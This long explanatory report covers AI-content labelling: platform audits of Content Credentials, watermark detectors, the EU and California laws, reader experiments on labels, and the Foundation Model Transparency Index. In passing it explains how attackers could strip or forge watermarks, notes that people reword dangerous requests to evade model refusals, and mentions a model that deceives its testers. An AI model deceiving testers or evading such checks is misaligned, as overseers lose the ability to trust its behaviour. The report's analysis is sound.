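Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only content from its in-app tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who has helped lead work on the standard, said that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

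Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before, and Google was adding credentials to its content more consistently. IPTC (2026), an analysis by a standards body for the news industry, explains much of what still went wrong. OpenAI and Google record that an image is AI-generated in Content Credentials, though they use different versions of the standard. Meta records it in simpler, older photo metadata that IPTC maintains.

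| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose marks it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google and OpenAI, but not Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, which is what a platform would score if it recognised two companies' marks perfectly and about a third of the test files came from each company. Their failures therefore seem to be a problem of formats, which IPTC thinks AI companies could reduce by adding both kinds of metadata. Instagram apparently ignores Content Credentials, although its owner helps to run the coalition. The bridge picture came from OpenAI, so it would have had a good chance of being labelled on LinkedIn, Pinterest or YouTube, but little chance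 on Instagram.

The two audits used different samples and tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Because all the test files were AI-generated, the audits can't show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. They also tested the easier case of content from companies that had promised to mark it, whereas someone who wants to deceive people can use a tool that adds no marks.

### Asking a detector

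If the network shows no label, the woman can save the picture and check it herself, but she first has to guess whose AI might have made it. Google's detector, available through its Gemini chatbot, finds SynthID in content from Google's tools. OpenAI's detector checks images from OpenAI's tools for SynthID and Content Credentials. Meta's checks for a different watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's covers content made with tools from its parent company, ByteDance.

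These limits are partly technical, since a decoder recognises only the kind of mark it has learned to find. But Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, and each company's checker still reports only on that company's content. Companies also have a security reason to control their decoders. An attacker with a copy could keep altering a picture until the mark disappeared, or learn to forge the mark on a real photograph. OpenAI therefore limits how many checks a customer can run. Nvidia's detector for newsrooms searches videos for statistical traces of AI generation rather than for watermarks. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

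If OpenAI's checker finds its mark in the bridge picture, the woman has good evidence that the picture is fake, but she learns very little from a "not_detected" result. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Content provenance*, an image with that result may be a real photograph, it may come from an older model or another company's, or someone may have stripped its credentials and degraded its watermark.

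The result can hide evidence that the checker has found. If an image has valid credentials from another company stating that AI made it, the outcome for Content Credentials is still "not_detected", because OpenAI didn't issue them. The response can name the other company in a separate field, but users wouldn't see this in an app that shows only the outcome.

A missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated. Suppose the woman expects 50 of every 100 pictures like this one to be AI-generated. Of those 50, 20 come from OpenAI's current tools, and the checker recognises 18 of them. That leaves 82 pictures with no detected mark, of which 32 (39%) are AI-generated. Finding no mark should therefore lower her suspicion only from 50% to 39%. If she thinks the person posting wanted to fool people and chose an unmarked tool, the missing mark shouldn't lower her suspicion at all.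 C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with enough users to fall under a new Californian law. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs. The researchers found no dedicated public detector for seven of the 13. They ran 243 tests, and only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised every image from its own AI tool. According to the EBU, Reuters had found in July that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

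### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act have placed duties on companies that make generative AI tools, but few of these duties guarantee that a viewer will see a label.

| Rule | Who has to act | What the viewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text | A mark that software can detect |
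| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Those who use AI professionally to make deepfakes or certain texts on matters of public interest | A notice she can see or hear |
| California's AI Transparency Act | AI providers with at least a million monthly users in the census's reading | A public detector for each provider's content |
| California's rule for platforms, from January 2027 | Large online platforms | Clear access to information about whether AI made or altered the content |

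Article 50(2) applied immediately to new AI systems, while providers of systems already on the market had a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Article 50(2) does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied.

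A provider can meet Article 50(2) of the Act with marks that no person can see. Article 50(4) requires a visible notice for deepfakes, which the European Commission defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The bridge picture fits this definition even though nobody appears in it. The EBU's survey is too broad in describing the Act as requiring labels on all AI-generated or modified content.

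A local newspaper that generated and published the picture would therefore have to label it. The man may not have to, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, though the Commission's guidelines interpret this exemption narrowly. The social network has no such duty under Article 50 if it only distributes the picture. According to the law firm William Fry, the guidelines only encourage such companies to preserve existing marks. Article 50 is therefore weakest at the distribution stage, where every platform failed the Post's test.

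The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. According to the Code, no single technique is yet effective, reliable, robust and interoperable enough to satisfy the Act. Signatories must therefore normally mark content with at least signed metadata and an invisible watermark, as OpenAI already does for images. IPTC believes that only C2PA currently meets the Code's description of signed metadata.

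The Code allows a single layer of marking for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and exempts very short text from watermarking. Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts. OpenAI began marking text in the EU in October 2026, but only approved organisations can check it. The public therefore has less help checking text than images.

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the provider section, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A provider that doesn't sign must persuade the authorities that its own methods are adequate. Signatories also promise to offer free detection tools and, where feasible, to keep existing metadata when their AI systems alter someone else's image. IPTC (2026), in a guide to the Code, adds that signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. A shared system could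 send each query to the right detector, or a readable signpost in the content could indicate which one to use, so the woman would no longer have to guess whose AI made the picture.

California's requirement for public detectors had no grace period, so the seven companies without a detector appeared to be breaking the law in August. The state's rule for platforms could help more people, since most viewers will never upload a picture to a detector. The Post reported that large platforms will have to make information about AI generation or alteration "conspicuously available". They can't show credentials they have deleted, so many will have to change how they process uploads.

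## How readers respond to AI labels

If the social network had labelled the picture of the collapsed bridge, the woman would still have had to decide what the label meant for the claim in the post. The label might also have changed how she saw the unlabelled pictures around it. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) measured both effects in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and an analysis plan filed in advance. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs, and six contained images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

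A third of the participants saw no labels. The rest saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. One group saw the label "AI-generated" and the other saw "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

Both labels lowered the ratings of AI images by about 0.09, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. The choice of word made no detectable difference, but the text under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the two labels overlapped. Even without a label, participants were fairly suspicious of the AI images, rating them about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.63 for the real photographs. A label reduced the average for AI images to about 0.18. The participants were young (31 on average) and confident in their internet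 skills, so the result may not apply to older users.

Seeing labels also raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019 (interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the direct effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this the implied authenticity effect and consider it a drawback of labelling, because platforms will always miss some synthetic images. Ratings rose by 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The rise for AI images could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two rises differ.

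### What a missing label is worth

Some increase in trust is justified. Suppose 30 of 100 images are synthetic and a platform labels a third of those. That leaves 90 unlabelled images, of which 20 are synthetic, so the chance that an unlabelled image is synthetic falls from 30% to 22%. If the platform never labels a real photograph by mistake, the general rule is:

odds that an unlabelled image is synthetic = odds before × (1 − share of synthetic images with a label)

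| Share of synthetic images labelled | Unlabelled images | Synthetic ones among them | Chance that an unlabelled image is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| One third | 90 | 20 | 22% |
| Two thirds | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| All | 70 | 0 | 0% |

In the German experiment, half the images were synthetic and half of those had labels, so three of the nine unlabelled images were synthetic. Someone who knew only these proportions should have raised their estimate that an unlabelled image was real from 50% to 67%. Participants' ratings rose by the equivalent of 2 percentage points. The comparison is rough because participants were not told the proportions and judged events rather than images. The labels also gave them a reason to be more suspicious, by alerting them that the feed contained AI images. But there is no sign in this result that they read too much into a missing label.

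The same inference can mislead a viewer who is worried about hoaxes. Suppose 5 of the 30 synthetic images are hoaxes whose makers removed every mark, so all ten labels go to harmless images. Hoaxes then make up 5% of all 100 images but 5.6% of the 90 without labels. A missing label therefore makes an image slightly more likely to be a hoax, even though it makes the image less likely to be synthetic. Viewers also can't work out the right adjustment, because platforms label some companies' images far more often than others'.

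### Made by AI, false or harmful

People can take a label as information about how a post was made, whether its claim is true, or whether it could do harm. These often come apart, as four possible posts about the bridge show:

| Post | Made with AI? | Claim true? | Likely to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generated picture of the collapse, presented as news | Yes | No | Yes |
| A real photograph of another collapsed bridge, with the same caption | No | No | Yes |
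| A generated illustration beside a correct notice that the bridge is closed | Yes | Yes | No |
| A generated picture of a dragon carrying off the bridge | Yes | No | No |

The label "AI-generated" describes only how content was made, but people also use it to judge whether the content is true. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans, across two experiments, posts with images that were both AI-generated and misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, participants rated "AI-generated" as much more helpful than "Misleading" for understanding how the content was made, and somewhat more helpful for judging whether it was true.

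Participants didn't treat the label "AI-generated" as much of a warning about harm. It had no clear effect on how willing they were to share a post in either experiment, whereas the labels "Manipulated" and "False" reduced sharing intentions in the first. A platform that wants to slow the spread of hoaxes may therefore need to say that a post is misleading, which requires somebody to check whether its claim is true as well as how the file was made.

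Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, isolated the confusion between an image's origin and a claim's truth. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the US to judge the claims in 24 posts, half with AI-generated images and half with photographs. Half the claims in each set were true, so a label gave no evidence of whether a claim was true.

People treated an image's AI label, or the lack of one, as evidence about whether the accompanying claim was true. Those who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with photographs. Labels helped with false claims illustrated with AI images, which people rejected 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from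 false ones (0.41 against 0.47 on a measure where 0 is guesswork), but the difference only just reached statistical significance.

For one group, the researchers labelled every AI image, so participants could safely assume that an unlabelled image was a photograph. Only half of the unlabelled images had true captions, however, so participants who took a missing label to mean the caption was true were wrong half the time. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake by describing the task as identifying false claims. The researchers also had to write true captions for AI images because they found too few real examples. If AI images accompany false news more often than photographs do, a label in a real feed is some evidence that the claim is false, but it is no substitute for checking the claim.

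### Why the experiments disagree

An experiment that uses only misleading images will make labels look good, because any loss of belief counts as an improvement. Wittenberg's team ran two further experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which some of the claims were true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels made AI-generated images in political news posts seem less authentic, as they should, but also lowered people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Labelling only some of the images made unlabelled content seem more authentic, as in Germany.

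Results also depend on what researchers ask. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) asked people separately where political images came from and whether they were true. Labels changed people's judgments of where the images came from but not of whether they were true, which is what an advocate of labelling would want. Asking both questions may have helped people keep the two judgments separate. A follow-up study found only limited evidence of an implied authenticity effect.

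AI labels affect how accurate text seems, even though readers can judge a passage by what it says. A picture of a collapsed bridge, by contrast, is persuasive mainly because people take it for a record of the event. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with 4,976 British and American participants. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines "False". Readers tended to assume that AI had done all the work, although the label didn't say so.

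A label can make a text seem less accurate without making it detectably less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses. Such a panel represents the public better than the volunteer panels used in most of this research. Participants read a news article about a universal basic income, and half the versions ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It made no detectable difference to support for the policy or to general concern about misinformation.

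In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who received a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

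The wording probably helped, since "expert AI model" implies competence. The subjects may have mattered too. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief by the same researchers, explains that they chose issues that were neither widely discussed nor highly polarising. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that labels will protect voters from persuasive AI, because readers can know that AI wrote an argument and still find it convincing.

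The most troubling result comes from Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026), which found that labelling posts as AI-generated made correct ones less credible and false ones more credible. Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were correct and half were based on known rumours. Some had a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The published coefficients appear to imply that it raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points.

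Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes factual-sounding claims more credible, but doubt that machines can explain things well, which makes correct posts less credible. Lin and Zhang also point to more favourable attitudes towards AI in China, but they didn't compare countries. The choice of posts may have contributed too. They used a pretest to select correct posts that people already found credible and false ones that people mostly didn't, so anything that made participants less sure of their first impressions would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle. The result needs repeating with other posts and a less alarming notice before anyone relies on it.

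Attitudes also seem to matter within countries. In Lin and Zhang's experiment, the label hurt correct posts more among people who disliked AI. In the British survey, half the participants first read a short neutral text about generative AI. For them, the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with roughly 0.24 for the others. Most of this research dates from 2023 to 2025, when many people knew little about these tools, so its effect sizes may be out of date.

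### The price of admitting it

Labels can also change what people think of whoever used the AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025) in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A law requiring disclosure therefore wouldn't prevent this loss of trust, though at least everyone who complied would face it.

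This gives people a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a publisher by 5 points, and getting caught hiding it would lower trust by 20. Hiding it then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in four. The chance could easily be lower than that for text, or for an AI image that detectors often miss. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout and hadn't disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that this fear was realistic.

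The penalty may be smaller in practice. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults a real article with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a credit or label, and then offered them the publisher's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% signed up in every group, and using a labelled AI image did not detectably reduce sign-ups.

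Readers can also penalize publishers that haven't used AI. In the same experiment, 47.2% of people who saw the real photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated, and a credit lowered this only to 42.9%. Publishers that say nothing about an image's origin can therefore still be suspected of using AI. People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was authentic. Their belief may not have caused their reluctance, since people who already distrusted the publisher may have been more likely to think the image was AI-generated.

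The publisher's stated reason for using AI also affects how readers respond. LeeYouk describes a study by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to a generated news image when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. Readers trusted the organisation most when it used real photographs.

### Disclosure as something owed

A publisher may owe readers disclosure even if it loses their trust as a result. If a reader trusts a picture less once she learns how it was made, part of her earlier trust depended on her not knowing. Staying silent to keep that trust would be pursuing trust instead of deserving it, which Onora O'Neill criticised. The US Society of Professional Journalists has long asked its members to label illustrations and re-enactments clearly, even though a re-enactment can be accurate in every detail. Viewers are entitled to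 know whether they are looking at a record of an event or somebody's idea of it. Many also want to know. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

The main objection to AI labels is that a true label can leave people with a false belief. If a health agency labels the drawing on an accurate vaccination notice as AI-generated, and some parents conclude that the advice is unreliable, the label has made them worse informed. This is a serious harm, but the agency can reduce it by stating that AI drew the picture and that the agency's doctors wrote and checked the advice. This would also address whether the advice is true, which readers already want to know. Hiding the use of AI would protect trust in the advice only until somebody found out.

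The duty is also weaker when the use of AI doesn't affect what the viewer is relying on. Colour-correcting a photo of a collapsed bridge, for example, doesn't change whether the bridge collapsed. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Meta replaced its label "Made with AI" with "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new label avoids implying that AI made the image, but viewers can learn less from it about whether AI made the whole image or edited a small part.

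More detailed disclosures avoid that vagueness. LeeYouk cites research on news articles that explained how the publisher had used AI and who had overseen it. Readers said they preferred the detail, and they checked the sources more often, but they also reported less trust and were less willing to subscribe. The publisher would count this as a failure, but the readers may have been better off, since checking the sources gave them a way to find out whether the article deserved their trust.

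## What AI companies disclose and who can use it

Companies that build AI models decide how much to tell the public about them, such as what data the models learned from, what dangers the company tested for and how many people use them. Since 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other US universities, has scored companies out of 100 for these disclosures. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argues that secrecy makes it harder for consumers, academics and policymakers to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm.

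### How the Index scores a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition of the index, which scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power, energy), 30 cover the model itself (its design, abilities and risks) and 36 cover what happens after release (who uses it, for what, and under which rules). The team drew the original 100 indicators from research on AI transparency and rewrote most of them in 2025 with advice from outside reviewers. Each indicator has notes on what counts as adequate disclosure. A company gets one point if it discloses enough and none if it doesn't.

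The team contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven sent in reports, and the team compiled reports on another six from public documents. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then correct the scores or disclose more, which raised their totals by an average of 9.7 points.

Because every indicator counts equally, a company earns as much for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests. It earns the same point whether those results are alarming or reassuring. In some cases, a company also gets the point for saying it lacks the information, provided it names who has it. A high score therefore means that outsiders can find out a lot about a company, but its model could still be worse than a more secretive rival's.

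| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| **Average of all companies scored that year** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

Meta had the highest score in 2023 and Amazon the lowest, though Fortune (2023) noted that Amazon had not yet generally released its model. The top score in 2024 was 85. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest so far, while the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last place with scores of 14. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although anyone can download their models. Downloading a model doesn't reveal what data it learned from or how people use it.

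The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand information because they take on a model's risks when they build products with it, while consumers are less able to use details such as those about training data. If so, companies have little commercial reason to write disclosures for the public.

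### How far transparency fell in 2025

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but most of that drop came from a change in which companies the team scored. The nine companies scored in both years fell by about 6 points on average, from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11 points came from replacing five companies that had averaged about 63 with four newcomers that averaged 21.5.

The team also changed the questions, keeping only 9 of the 100 indicators the same, adapting 36 from the old list and adding 55. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, such as those for which a company has to disclose its five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Nobody has scored the 2025 disclosures against the 2024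 questions, so it's impossible to say how much of the 6-point fall comes from the new list.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the writing to the team, partly because they could disclose information that wasn't already public. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Of the nine companies, only IBM and Writer improved, and the other seven lost an average of nearly 15 points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

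As of early December 2026, the team had not published a newer edition. The scores therefore describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect and before the EU could fine companies for failing to publish summaries of their training data.

### What a lay reader can learn from a system card

Much of the information the Index scores comes from system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests, limits and risks. The system card for o3, OpenAI's main model in May 2025, shows what these documents tend to cover. OpenAI has since replaced o3, but it is the latest OpenAI model the Index has scored. The scores count everything OpenAI disclosed about o3, in its system card and elsewhere.

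| Subject | Points for o3 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards built into the model | 4 of 5 |
| Risks | 3 of 5 |
| Abilities | 1 of 4 |
| How the company acquired its data | 1 of 12 |
| Size and content of the training data | 0 of 5 |
| Computing power, energy and water | 0 of 9 |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and design | 0 of 4 |

OpenAI was one of only four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. It was also one of three that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. A lay reader could learn which dangers OpenAI had considered and what it had done about them, and could later hold it to those statements.

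A user can't conclude from a high refusal rate that a model is safe for her purposes. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests. If people made a million such requests and the rate held, the model would comply with 10,000 of them. The rate might not hold, since people who want dangerous help will try wordings that the testers didn't. Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests. IBM was the only company to publish the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

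Scores for a model's abilities are easier to read but can also mislead. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions appeared in the training data. The model gets all 40 right, along with 30 of the other 60. The company can truthfully report a score of 70%, though the model gets only 50% right on questions it hasn't seen. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their tests overlapped with their training data.

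Most readers would struggle to use even IBM's disclosures. IBM published scores for one version of its Granite model on seven kinds of harm, where higher is better, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information. A reader can see that leaks were the weakest area, but not whether 0.81 means one leak in every five attempts or whether to paste medical records into the model. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, while the Index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's main model, a difference that a lay reader could easily miss.

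The information companies disclose can also be hard to find. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent search too. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. Specialists overlooked this much after weeks of work, so an ordinary user has little chance of finding it all.

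Model cards, the shorter documents that usually accompany models for download, leave out even more. Their inventors had nutrition labels in mind, but most developers, unlike food companies, can leave any section blank. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of October 2022 in *What's documented in AI?*. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to check which sections developers had filled in.

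| Section | All cards | Cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made a model and seldom said how well it worked or where it failed. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections in model cards contained results, or about 4% of all cards. Software wrote about 85% of the environmental sections, which suggests that developers disclose more when it takes no effort.

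The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each card. Downloads of these models rose moderately compared with similar models that got no new card. Developers evidently notice cards, though more downloads don't show that they chose better models. The data are four years old and mostly concern models that the public never uses directly.

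### What users want to know

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) compares what different groups want from disclosure with what they think they get. It reports a survey of 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it or build products with it, and 56 who make or advise on AI policy. All three groups cared most about whether output is accurate and whether their data stay private.

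| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Have heard of or used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Have heard of or used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

End-users who knew about system cards also found them less useful than builders did, rating them 69 out of 100 against 80.

The researchers then asked about 13 forms of transparency, from source citations to independent audits. Participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5 and answered whether an AI tool they used offered it. From these answers the researchers calculated a gap for each group:

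importance = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4 × 100

availability = "yes" answers ÷ ("yes" answers + "no" answers) × 100

gap = importance − availability

If a group gives citations an average rating of 4.2, citations score 80 for importance. If 30 people say their tool offers citations, 30 say it doesn't and 40 don't know, availability is 50% and the gap is 30 points.

The average gap was about 35 points for end-users, 17 to 19 for builders and 22 to 23 for policymakers (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures). The groups rated importance almost equally, so the difference between them comes from what they think is available. End-users' largest gap, at 55 points, was for knowing how confident the system is in its answer. This was also among the largest gaps for builders (29) and policymakers (30).

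The gaps are better for comparing groups than for measuring need, because they subtract a percentage of people from a rating. If everyone gives a feature a middling 3 and half of them lack it, the gap is zero. The calculation also excludes people who didn't know whether a feature was available, who made up 121 of the 400 participants for independent audits. In the example above, counting the 40 uncertain people as lacking citations would raise the gap from 30 points to 50.

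Smith and colleagues see the difference between the groups as a sign of builders' power, since builders decide what to disclose and in what form. That is plausible, but builders may also know where to look, or use different tools. The survey can't separate these explanations because it measured what people believed was available and didn't check the tools.

The sample has limits too. The researchers recruited most participants through a paid survey website and the rest, including many of the policymakers, through their own contacts and people those contacts knew. Everyone spoke English, about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and nearly half were aged 25 to 34. The sample included only 56 policymakers, so the difference between their 49% and the builders' 53% is too small to be meaningful. The difference between end-users and the other two groups is too large to attribute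 to chance, though a more representative sample could give different percentages.

The survey also asked people to choose the three most useful kinds of information in a particular situation. When end-users imagined asking a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours, 74% chose sources, 44% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for, and 39% chose its confidence. Only 6% chose a public document about how the system was built and what its risks were.

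These choices make sense, because someone with a headache needs to know whether to believe a particular answer, while a system card describes the model's behaviour in general. A confidence rating could also help her if it tended to be lower for wrong answers, as in the experiment with reworded explanations.

Suggesting confidence ratings may also make people want them more. In *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people who develop or use language models, asking open questions instead of giving them a list to choose from. Only 2% mentioned confidence in individual answers. Most interviewees worked for companies that develop or sell AI, so their priorities may differ from the public's.

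### Seeing a system and governing it

Better-written cards would solve only part of the problem, according to *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), an influential critique by the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford. They dispute the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then hold someone accountable for it. A system consists of people, rules and data as well as code, and looking at one part may not reveal how they work together. The system also keeps changing after the disclosure. A company can hide important information in a mass of documents while appearing open. Even people who understand a problem may have no power to make the company fix it.

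Amsterdam's welfare claimants understood the city's model well enough to object to it, but they couldn't stop the city from piloting it. A chatbot user is in a similar position. If she reads in a system card that a model sometimes deceives its testers, she can stop using it, but she can't make the company withdraw it, and her bank or doctor may keep using it.

Defenders of disclosure argue that users don't have to read a model card to benefit from it. Few patients read drug trial results, but patients benefit because regulators and researchers read them. Something similar happened in 2025, when Google was late publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Few Gemini users were probably waiting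 for them, but the commitment gave lawmakers grounds to challenge the company.

This is a good reason to publish documents that most people will never open, and Smith and colleagues warn against using their survey to justify publishing less. But this argument assumes that journalists, researchers and regulators have enough information and some influence over the company. When a company refuses to take part, the Index team has little information about it and little influence over it. Where Anthropic disclosed nothing, its entry often repeated a sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property", which appears for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, including the risk that details of its computing power would help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. Some of these reasons may be sound, but outsiders can't judge them without the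 information the company is withholding.

Users also have to decide which experts to believe. In a discussion group Smith and colleagues held with end-users, one participant asked of AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" A law can specify who holds a company responsible, which a system card can't do.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

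| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

A safety framework describes how a company will look for catastrophic risks, what level of danger will lead it to act and how it will protect the model from theft. Under SB 53, the report on each new model must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties overlap with what companies already put in system cards, but a company can no longer stop disclosing this information when it becomes inconvenient, as several did between the 2024 and 2025 editions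 of the Index.

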